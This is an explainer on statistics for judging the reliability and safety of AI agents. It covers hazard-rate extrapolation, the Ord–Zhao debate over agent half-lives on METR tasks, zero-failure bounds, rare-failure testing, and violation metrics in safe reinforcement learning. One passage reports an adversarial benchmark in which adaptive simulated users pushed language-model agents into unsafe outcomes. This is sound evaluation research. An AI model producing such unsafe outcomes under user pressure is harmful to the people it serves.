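Wear causes the opposite error. If a rover's wheels degrade so that its hazard rate is 0.00000002 multiplied by the step number, the rate at step 1,000 is 0.00002, and 99% of rovers have survived. By step 10,000 the rate is ten times higher and only 37% have survived, but projecting from the first 1,000 steps gives 90%.

Drift in the environment has a similar effect, such as when dust builds up on a camera or winter arrives at a site tested in summer. The projection will then be too optimistic even if every step of the test was accurate.

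Mixing can hide this kind of growing risk. In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, half the devices have a high constant failure rate and the other half start with a very low rate that climbs steadily. No device gets safer, but the pooled rate falls at first as the high-rate devices drop out. It then rises as the others wear out, so anyone who stopped watching early would see only the fall.

Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) show in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates* that mixing two kinds of unit can be enough to make the pooled failure rate fall, even if neither kind becomes more reliable. In one case, 70% of the units wear out and 30% have a low constant failure rate. The pooled rate begins to fall when about half of the units that wear out are still working. They also prove that this reversal can happen even when the individual failure rates rise exponentially.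 Engineers often pool data from different sources to get a larger sample, but a falling failure rate in such data is weak evidence that any single machine is becoming more reliable.

An agent that is still learning breaks the third premise at every update. Learning often lowers the risk, but an update can also send the agent into states it has never visited. Suppose an old version of a policy ran for 90,000 steps without a failure and the current version has run for 10,000. Only the 10,000 steps are direct evidence about the current version. To use the other 90,000, a team needs some reason to think the update didn't raise the risk.

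### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The longest argument about these premises concerns AI agents that do office and programming work. Its data come from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks, records how long people need for the same tasks, and plots the agents' success rate against that human time. An agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which its success rate crosses 50%. A failure in this debate means that the agent didn't complete the task, which usually harms nobody, and an agent could do damage while completing one. The debate is about how to extrapolate, and its hazard rates don't measure how often agents cause harm.

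Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute that a human would need for the task. Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so its time horizon would be a half-life.

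The hypothesis predicts that an agent will reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as those on which it reaches 50%, since 0.8 cubed is about one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 rather than the predicted 0.32. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. People did not fit as well. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, well above what the hypothesis predicts.

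In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. A k of 1 gives a constant hazard rate, a lower k a falling one and a higher k a rising one. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but k hardly changed.

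The shape matters most far from the 50% point. These are the success rates that the formula gives for three workers with the same time horizon:

| Shape k | Task 1/100 as long as the horizon | Task as long as the horizon | Task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 96% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 88% | 50% | 20% |

METR uses a log-logistic curve, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves nearly agree in the middle, but Ord reports that the Weibull estimate of the task length an agent completes 99% of the time is one-twentieth of the log-logistic estimate. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

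### Zhao's objection

In METR's data each task has one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. Zhao proves that such a curve cannot show that risk falls as a task goes on. METR's log-logistic curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β),

where T₅₀ is the time horizon and β the steepness. Zhao assumes that every task has a Weibull hazard of the same shape k, multiplied by a frailty that makes some tasks harder than others. A curve with steepness β can then come from any k of β or more. If β is 0.8, for example, the hazard rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Only a β above 1 settles anything, because it leaves a rising rate as the only possibility. The result for Weibull curves is similar: a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the true k is at least 0.6.

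Zhao also simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant hazard rate. A Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the typical value that had persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant rate. This is the same error as in the two-maps example, with hard and easy tasks in place of dangerous and mild maps. Ord had described this possibility in a 2025 footnote but did not return to it in the revision.

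Running each task more than once can recover some of the missing information. In the example with two kinds of map, the chance that two 1,000-step runs on the same map both survive is 0.56. If all maps were alike, it would be 0.68 squared, or 0.46, so the higher figure shows that the maps differ in risk. The 0.56 also equals the survival rate of a single 2,000-step run, because two runs of 1,000 steps carry the same risk as one run of 2,000 when the hazard rate is constant. The single long run would be more dangerous than the two short ones if risk rose during a run, and safer if risk fell.

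Zhao's formula generalises this comparison:

P(both runs of length t succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

With k = 1 the right-hand side is S(2t), as on the maps. With k = 2 it is S(1.41t).

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data. In the main analyses, no confidence interval indicated a falling hazard rate, and the intervals indicated a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older release and nine of the ten in the newer. But when Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating how long they would take, this was true of only three of the five and none of the ten. The result also depends on the runs being independent. If runs of the same task tend to fail together for some incidental reason, such as a shared server, the method is biased towards finding a rising rate.

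### The prefix assumption

Repeated runs still involve comparing tasks of different lengths, which requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps when they are the whole task. Results recorded only at the end of each task can seldom show that this assumption is false, because a single survival curve can fit any success rates that fall with length, whatever happened in the early steps of the long tasks.

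To test the assumption, Zhao used a task in which a model computes a chain of numbers, each from the one before:

xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

The prompt lists all the a's and b's. A chain of 24 steps is the first half of a chain of 48, and a program can check every step. Each of four experiments used 100 new chains and ran each chain eight times at each length, and the main tests were fixed in advance. The experiments measured the share of runs that got all the steps common to both lengths right.

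| Experiment | Model | Chain lengths | Loss of accuracy on the common steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In the replication, much of the difference arose near the end of those 24 steps. Under one of its settings, about 2% of runs that were still correct after step 18 failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13% when it continued.

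Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the loss, and much of the rest appeared when Zhao asked for more answers from the same lists. In the third experiment, Zhao also set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, and the error rate returned to that of a short chain.

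The experiments show that the assumption fails in at least one setting, and that this makes risk appear to rise more steeply within a task than it actually does. They cover only two small models and one artificial task, so they don't show that METR's tasks violate the assumption. Even so, Ord's original hypothesis and the revision each have less support from their curves than they seemed to.

Robot tests that record survival at every step can often avoid the prefix assumption. If neither the policy nor the environment depends on the time limit, the first 1,000 steps of a 10,000-step run are the same test as a 1,000-step run. The tests differ if the agent can see the limit and saves its battery for a long mission, or if a longer mission comes with longer instructions. A team can check for a difference by running the same maps under two time limits and comparing survival at step 1,000.

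### What zero failures prove

The best possible test record has no failures in it. If an agent with hazard rate h takes n steps, the chance that it never fails is (1 − h)ⁿ. The highest h that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the exact 95% upper limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for medical trials. For large n it is very close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for reading reports of operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients.

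After 100,000 steps without a failure, the hazard rate could still be as high as 0.00003 per step, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of failure is 3% in the next 1,000 steps, 26% in the next 10,000 and 95% in the next 100,000. A failure-free test of any length is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a 95% chance of failure over the same number of steps again. To show with 95% confidence that an agent has at least a 95% chance of surviving another 100,000 steps, a team would need about 5.8 million steps without a failure.

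According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimate that existing fleets could need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish that a car is safe before it goes on sale.

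The rule of three relies on the same three premises as any other projection. Suppose a team runs the rover with degrading wheels 100 times for 1,000 steps each. The team has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the rule would give an upper bound of 26% on the risk of failure in a 10,000-step mission. The real risk is 63%. The rule underestimates it because all 100,000 observed steps come from the first 1,000 steps of a run, when the wheels are less worn.

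If an agent is tested on different maps and the risk depends mainly on the map, the sample size is the number of maps. Surviving on 100 maps is still consistent with 3% of all maps being deadly, however many steps the agent took on each.

Treating the upper limit as an estimate is also a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative can backfire when they go into further predictions or decisions. For example, a team that took the upper limit as a well-tested agent's hazard rate might replace that agent with a more dangerous one. The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation. This starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the team already believes about the hazard rate, and updates it with the record.

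The choice of prior strongly affects the estimate when there are no failures to learn from. With a prior that treats all hazard rates as equally likely, an agent with a clean record has a 50% chance of surviving the same number of steps again. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who claim no prior knowledge, the chance is 71%. Both are far above the 5% at the upper limit, so the paper favours a prior based on real information, such as the record of similar machines.

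Adding up the limits for separate dangers gives a total that is too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out for combined probabilities in general. If a rover has met no pits, rockfalls or floods in 100,000 steps, the three separate limits add up to 0.00009. But the rover has also gone 100,000 steps without any failure, so the limit for all three together is still 0.00003.

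### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Since waiting for failures takes so long, researchers look for them where they are most likely. Suppose a rover fails in one run out of ten on 1% of maps and never fails on the others. The overall failure rate is 0.001 per run, and a thousand runs on randomly chosen maps have a 37% chance of producing no failures. If researchers know which maps are dangerous, 100 runs on those maps will produce about ten failures. Multiplying the failure rate on those maps, 0.1, by their 1% share gives the overall rate of 0.001. Random testing would need about 11,000 runs to estimate that rate with the same precision.

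This method is called importance sampling. In its general form, the tester picks risky situations more often than they naturally occur, then weights each result by the situation's natural frequency divided by how often the tester picked it. The weighted average is unbiased as long as every situation that can lead to failure has some chance of being picked. The hard part in practice is finding the risky situations, because the tester has few failures to learn from when the agent is good.

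Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a predictor on failures from early in an agent's training, when failures are frequent, and used it to pick out situations where the finished agent might also fail. On simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, this found failures and estimated their rate orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The method works well if the finished agent fails in the same situations as its earlier versions. A kind of failure that only the finished agent has could go unnoticed for as long as under random testing, or longer.

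Feng, Sun and colleagues later trained the traffic around an autonomous vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and corrected for how rare those manoeuvres are on real roads (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Splitting is an alternative for failures that develop in stages. Suppose one run in 100 brings a rover to the edge of a pit, and one in 100 of those ends in a fall, for an overall rate of one in 10,000. The tester makes 1,000 runs, saves the simulator's state in the ten or so that reach an edge, and restarts each from that state 100 times with different random events. This should give about ten falls from 2,000 full or partial runs, where ordinary testing would need 100,000. However, because the ten falls come from only ten edges, they give a less precise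 estimate of the failure rate than ten independent falls would. The method also requires a simulator, since nobody can save and restore the state of a physical robot this way.

Asif and colleagues tested language-model agents with simulated users. When the user adapted to the agent's replies instead of ignoring them, the rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o failed in 23% of set-ups when the researchers ran each once, and in 42% at least once in five attempts. If every set-up had carried the same risk, five attempts would have found a failure in 73% of them, so the failures were concentrated in certain set-ups. The benchmark doesn't weight its attacks by how often people would try them, so its percentages are useful for comparing agents and finding weaknesses, but not for projecting how long an agent would last in ordinary use.

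## Counting and weighing safety violations during training

A failure happens at most once in a run, so survival statistics only need to record when it happened. Recoverable harm, such as brushing against a vase, can happen many times in one episode, so measuring it means adding up the events.

Researchers usually do this with a constrained Markov decision process. This is the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, with two additions. The environment gives a cost c(t) at each step, and a person chooses the cost budget d. If an episode has T steps, the expected cost of a policy π is

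J_c(π) = E[ c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T) ],

and the agent has to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those with J_c(π) ≤ d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write a safety limit, of which this is one of the most popular.

Ray and colleagues object to subtracting the cost from the reward and letting an ordinary algorithm maximise the difference, because the designer would have to guess how much reward a unit of cost is worth and could not check the guess before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tried this method with one fixed penalty in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks. At the easiest level, the trained policy's average cost per episode was 151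 in a box-pushing task and 1 in a task where a humanoid had to keep below a speed limit, against a budget of 25 in both.

### The Safety Gym protocol

That budget comes from Safety Gym, as does much of the usual test setup for these algorithms. Its 18 tasks combine three robots, three jobs and two densities of dangers. The robots are a simple sliding one, a wheeled one and a four-legged one called Doggo. They have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, and the dangers include forbidden circles on the floor, vases, pillars and moving objects.

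Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25. They trained each algorithm with three seeds, meaning three repeats that start from different random numbers. Training lasted 10 million steps for the first two robots and 100 million for Doggo. They measured the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is

ρ = all cost incurred during training / all steps taken.

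They compared five algorithms: PPO, TRPO, a "Lagrangian" version of each, and CPO. PPO and TRPO ignore cost. The Lagrangian versions penalize cost, with a weight that rises while the agent is over the cost limit and falls while it is under. CPO instead calculates at every update the best change that should keep the agent within the limit. The results below are averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO scores 1. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the finished policy's cost exceeds the limit of 25.

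| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but also at least two-thirds of the reward. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the cost budget but didn't learn the task, with a reward of 0.00 on the same scale.

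The ranking rule places any agent that ends training within budget above any agent that doesn't. If two agents are both within budget and have trained for equally long, one ranks higher if it does better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other. The rule therefore considers the finished policy first and the harm done during training second. For example, an agent that spent most of its training at a cost of 200 but finished within budget at 24 ranks above one that stayed over budget at 26 throughout.

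A sharp threshold also exaggerates small differences in cost. Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe only if its average cost is below 25. In their easiest goal-reaching task, the FOCOPS algorithm earned the most reward, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1. The best result that counted as safe was PPO-Lagrangian's, with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9.

Ray and colleagues admit that their choice of cost rate as a measure is "potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Unlike total cost, the rate can be compared between runs of somewhat different lengths. It also counts all cost, including cost within the budget, because they hold that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. The rate is also easy to compare with the budget. If the average training episode met the budget, the cost rate ρ is at most d/T, the budget divided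 by the episode length, which is 0.025 for Safety Gym.

They also point out two weaknesses of the cost rate. First, harm done early in training can be averaged away over a much longer run. If an agent takes 10,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 0.01 after 1 million steps to 0.001 after 10 million, though the harm is the same. Second, a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

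### What a budget of 25 allows

Since each unsafe step costs 1, a cost of 25 in 1,000 steps means that 2.5% of steps are unsafe. A training run of 10 million steps at this rate contains 250,000 unsafe steps and still meets the standard. This may be acceptable if each unsafe step only scuffs a vase. If each were fatal, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps would be 0.975 to the power 1,000, or about one in a hundred billion.

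The same budget is almost meaningless for failures. Suppose that driving into a pit costs 1. A failure ends the episode, so an episode costs either 0 or 1, and the expected cost is the probability of failure. Random, the rover that is lost in 63 episodes out of 100, has an expected cost of 0.63, well within a budget of 25. For failures, the budget has to be 1 minus the survival rate that the team requires. Careful, at 0.049, would meet a budget of 0.05, but Random would not. The cost rate is now failures divided by steps, which is the hazard rate: 0.001 for Random and 0.00005 for Careful.

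A budget is also hard to interpret without the episode length. Tomilin and colleagues use a budget of 25 for all their tasks, but episodes last 200 steps in one task and 2,000 in others, so the permitted cost per step falls from 0.125 in the shortest episodes to 0.0125 in the longest.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) proposes a budget of zero where safety is critical, because a positive budget mixes up the problem statement with a setting that makes the algorithm work. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that the agent practically never takes an unsafe step. The paper applies this budget only to the finished policy and assumes that training happens somewhere harmless.

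A zero budget is hard to meet even for finished policies, and much harder during training. According to *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), agents with a budget near zero often either stop improving or exceed it, especially when episodes last thousands of steps. Tightening a budget lowers reward well before the budget reaches zero. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

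### Violations that cancel out

Suppose each episode in the first half of a training run has a cost of 0, and each episode in the second half has a cost of 50. The average is 25, so the run's cost rate meets the Safety Gym standard, although every episode in the second half had a cost of twice the budget.

The same problem runs through much of the theory. If πₖ is the policy in episode k, there are two ways to add up violations over K episodes:

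- with cancellation, Σₖ [ J_c(πₖ) − d ];
- without cancellation, Σₖ max( J_c(πₖ) − d, 0 ).

In the first sum, an episode under budget can offset one over budget. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an agent that alternates between the two can total zero even though every second episode is unsafe. The second sum is never smaller than the first, as *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes, so an upper limit on the second also applies to the first.

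Lagrangian methods tend to produce this alternation. The penalty on violations rises while the agent is over its safety limit. Once the agent becomes cautious enough, the penalty falls and the agent starts taking risks again. The policies can average out to a good one even though the current policy keeps oscillating around it. In small test environments, Müller and colleagues found that the standard method kept accumulating violations, while a version with an added term to damp the oscillations brought the violations under control.

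Theoretical guarantees against cancellation have improved quickly. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues proved that the second sum grows roughly no faster than the square root of the number of episodes under their algorithm. With four times as many episodes, the bound doubles, so the permitted violation per episode halves. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) presents an algorithm whose bound hardly grows after a certain point in training, but its guarantee on reward is weaker. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and the constants grow with both.

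### Cumulative violation and the CRAX results

Tomilin and colleagues apply the no-cancellation rule to experiments. If C(t) is the average episode cost after t steps of training, and training runs from T₀ to T₁, the cumulative violation is

CumViol = 1 / ( d × (T₁ − T₀) ) × ∫ max( C(t) − d, 0 ) dt.

Cumulative violation is the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the budget. The run that spent half of training at 0 and half at 50 overshoots by 25 for half the time, so its cumulative violation is 0.5. A steady run at 25 scores 0 because it never exceeds the budget.

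The experiments used a physics simulator that runs on graphics processors, which made it practical to train each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds. For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues report cumulative violation on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks. They also report how fast each method learned, measured as the area under its reward curve relative to the best final reward on that task.

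P3O, which steadily raises its penalty on cost while the agent is over budget, had the highest average learning score, 0.59. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.51, and PPO-PID, a variant designed to reduce swings in its penalty on cost, scored 0.48. But P3O had the highest cumulative violation on all but one task. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself.

All four methods finished the humanoid task within budget, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it during training, which a table of final results would not show. P3O had the highest reward among the safe methods in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, so a team choosing by the finished policy would often pick the algorithm that does the most harm during training. PPO-PID and PPO-Lagrangian had similar final results on many tasks, but PPO-PID had the lower cumulative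 violation on every task where either exceeded the budget.

A score of zero can also mean that the task was easy. No method exceeded the budget when a humanoid had to move under a low ceiling or a two-legged walker had to avoid patches of ground, but even PPO, which ignores cost, ended those tasks within budget.

Cumulative violation ignores cost below the budget, so an agent that stays at 24 throughout scores the same as one that stays at 0. Reporting the cost rate alongside it fixes this. A harder problem is that C(t) is an average over many episodes. The formula prevents safe stages of training from cancelling out unsafe ones, but safe episodes can still cancel out unsafe ones in the same batch. If half the episodes in each batch cost 0 and half cost 50, C(t) is always 25 and the cumulative violation is zero.

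### How many repeats

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much such results depend on the random seed. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task and calculated the 95% confidence interval of the final score from different numbers of seeds. Averaged over methods, tasks, rewards and costs, the interval was ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Beyond five seeds, it narrowed only slowly.

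Three seeds, as in Safety Gym, are therefore very few for judging one task. An interval of 40% either side of a cost of 25 runs from 15 to 35, so a team can't tell whether the policy is within budget. Safety Gym's table is more reliable than a single-task result because it averages 18 tasks. The number of seeds needed varies a lot by task. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on the goal-reaching and circling tasks but about 30% on three harder ones.

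A narrow interval from few seeds can also arise by chance. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

### Harm late in an episode

Many algorithms discount future cost in the same way as future reward. The expected cost becomes

E[ c(0) + γc(1) + γ²c(2) + … ],

where the steps now count from 0 and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With the common choice of 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for 0.7% of the same cost at step 0. The first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight.

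Discounting also changes the size of the budget. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a limit r on the share of unsafe steps into a discounted budget of about r/(1 − γ) for a long episode. For Safety Gym's 2.5% and γ = 0.99, the budget is 2.5. The conversion assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode, and it can give absurd results when they are not. An agent that is unsafe only in its first three steps has a discounted cost of 2.97, which exceeds the budget. An agent that is safe for 500 steps and then unsafe for the next 500 has a discounted cost of 0.65, which is well within the budget.

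Wachi and colleagues prove a result that shows the same effect from another side. A limit on the total cost of every episode is equivalent to a limit on each step, namely whatever remains of the budget. With discounting, the remainder η changes according to

η(t + 1) = ( η(t) − c(t) ) / γ,

so unspent budget grows by about 1% per step when γ is 0.99. One unit saved at the start can pay for 152 units of cost at step 500.

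This may explain some odd results in CRAX. One of its methods, PPO-Sauté, includes the remaining budget in the agent's observations. On the goal-reaching task, the average cost was 100 with a budget discount of 0.95, 94 with 0.99 and 0.2 with 0.999. Unspent budget grew slowly enough to stay scarce only with the 0.999 discount, and the agent earned no reward in that case.

*ACPO* (2023) argues that discounted limits steer algorithms towards policies that are safe in the short term but not the long term, and trains with a limit on the long-run average cost per step instead. The problem is easier to fix in measurement, because researchers can report undiscounted totals whatever algorithm they used in training. Tomilin and colleagues do this, even though they define their limit with a discount.

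### The chance of any violation

An expected cost doesn't show how many episodes contained a violation. Two more invented rovers can bump into rocks without breaking. Bumper hits a rock once in every episode. Grinder hits nothing in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the other one it gets wedged against a rock for 100 steps in a row. If each step of contact costs 1, both have an expected cost of 1 per episode and practically the same cost rate.

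A chance constraint limits the probability of any violation during the episode:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ ξ.

Bumper's probability is 1 and Grinder's is 0.01. If the rocks were people, most of us would care about this difference.

The two kinds of limit are related. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and adding up the chance of an unsafe step at each step gives the expected number of unsafe steps. So

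P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ expected number of unsafe steps.

Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that an expected-cost limit can serve as a conservative substitute for a chance constraint. An expected cost of 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. But the inequality gives no information once the expected cost reaches 1, because no probability can exceed 1. A budget of 25, for example, allows a violation in every episode.

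Stricter limits must hold with probability 1, either for the total cost of the episode or for the cost of each step. Wachi and colleagues note that these limits usually increase safety and reduce reward. In their table of algorithms that learn by acting in the environment, nine of the ten that limit the cost of each step with probability 1 guarantee safety during training, compared with only one of those that limit expected total cost. These guarantees depend on assumptions about the environment, so researchers still need to measure violations.

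The phrase "safe with high probability" can refer to the learning process instead of the episode. For example, the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy it runs during training has an expected cost within the budget. Single episodes can still exceed the budget, as with any limit on expected cost.

### The worst episodes

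Grinder looks better than Bumper under a chance constraint but has by far the worse bad days. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, measures these. For a share α, it is the average cost of the worst α of episodes:

CVaR_α = E[ C | C is among the worst α of episode costs ].

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. At α = 0.1, Bumper scores 1. Grinder's worst ten episodes in 100 include one with a cost of 100 and nine with no cost, so it scores 10. A chance constraint therefore favors Grinder and CVaR favors Bumper, so a team has to decide whether it is worried about any contact at all or about long contact before choosing a measure.

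*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) used CVaR to measure the cost of complete episodes after training, for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. It found substantial violations that average cost had hidden. For example, one policy's mean cost was within budget, but the mean over its worst 10% of episodes exceeded it. Applying the same calculation to training episodes would cover exploration.

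The average and CVaR together can reveal more than either alone. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, trained CPO on a goal-reaching task with a cost budget of 25. The finished policy had an average cost of 42.6, and the worse half of its episodes averaged 85.2. Since the second number is exactly twice the first, the better half must have had zero cost. The other episodes were far over budget, and almost none were near the average.

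Estimating CVaR takes many episodes. Eckel and colleagues tested each policy on ten episodes in this task, so the worse half was five episodes per seed, and an estimate for the worst 10% would have depended on just one.

### Unbroken stretches of unsafe steps

CVaR still uses the total cost of an episode, so 25 scattered unsafe steps count the same as 25 in a row. Eckel and colleagues argue that one long violation is more harmful than a few brief ones. In their example, two paths have similar total costs, but one stays in the forbidden area for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They also see more value in brief violations, since steps near the edge of a forbidden area teach the agent where the edge is.

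Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. It takes the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in an episode and divides it by the length of the episode. The calculation groups episodes into rollouts, which are the batches that an agent collects between updates of its policy. For a made-up training run with 50-step episodes it goes like this:

1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
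2. Find the longest unsafe stretch in each episode. If one rollout has three episodes with stretches of 8, 3 and 0 steps, the shares are 0.16, 0.06 and 0.
3. Keep the largest share in each rollout, here 0.16.
4. Keep only the worst rollouts. If the first third has 20 rollouts and the risk level is 0.1, this leaves two, say with shares of 0.60 and 0.50.
5. Average them. The EMCC for the first third is 0.55.

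Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms with three seeds each. Some tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Others came from Circle2D, a small environment of their own in which the agent tries to get near the centre of a forbidden circle by using a safe corridor. The algorithms included TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and three methods that also learn from stored past experience: SAC-Lagrangian, SAC-LB and WCSAC, which limits CVaR in place of the average cost. These are the results that matter most for judging the measure, all at a risk level of 0.1:

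| Task (budget) | Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC in each third of training | Cost of finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D-3 (5) | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 8.3 |
| Circle2D-3 (5) | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Circle2D-3 (5) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 9.0 |
| PointCircle (25) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 75 |
| PointCircle (25) | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 182 |
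| Hopper (25) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.85, 0.46, 0.24 | 15 |
| Hopper (25) | SAC-LB | 0.73 | 0.76, 0.84, 0.90 | 369 |

The comparison of CPO and WCSAC on Circle2D-3 is the strongest evidence for using EMCC. Both took the same share of unsafe steps during training, but in the last third, WCSAC's worst episodes still had half their steps in a single unsafe stretch, compared with a fifth for CPO. Cost rate alone would not show this difference. The ranking reverses for the finished policies, with WCSAC's almost perfectly safe and CPO's over the cost budget.

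On PointCircle, SAC-Lagrangian took unsafe steps at twice TRPO-Lagrangian's rate and ended with a cost of 182, seven times the budget. Yet it had the lower EMCC in every third of training. Eckel and colleagues present this as an advantage of EMCC, because the cost curves did not show how long TRPO-Lagrangian's violations lasted.

Whether EMCC ranks the two agents correctly depends on the harm. If the forbidden area is a hot surface that a robot can touch briefly without damage, SAC-Lagrangian's many short visits may well be safer. If each entry risks hitting someone, SAC-Lagrangian is more dangerous because it enters repeatedly, and EMCC ranks the two in the wrong order. An agent that alternates between unsafe and safe steps is unsafe half the time, but its longest unsafe stretch in a 1,000-step episode is one step, or 0.001 of the episode.

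Part of the gap may also come from the number of episodes in each rollout. On PointCircle, TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per rollout and SAC-Lagrangian collected one, so step 3 picks the worst of 20 episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian and the only episode for SAC-Lagrangian. Suppose two agents behave identically, with a share of 0.8 in one episode out of 20 on average and 0.1 in the rest. With one episode per rollout, half of the worst 10% of rollouts are ordinary, and EMCC is 0.45. With 20 episodes per rollout, 64% of rollouts contain at least one bad episode, so the worst 10% all do, and EMCC is 0.8. Comparing blocks with the same number of episodes would remove this difference. The effect can't explain why CPO scored lower than WCSAC, because CPO's figure came from the worst of ten episodes, which would tend to raise it.

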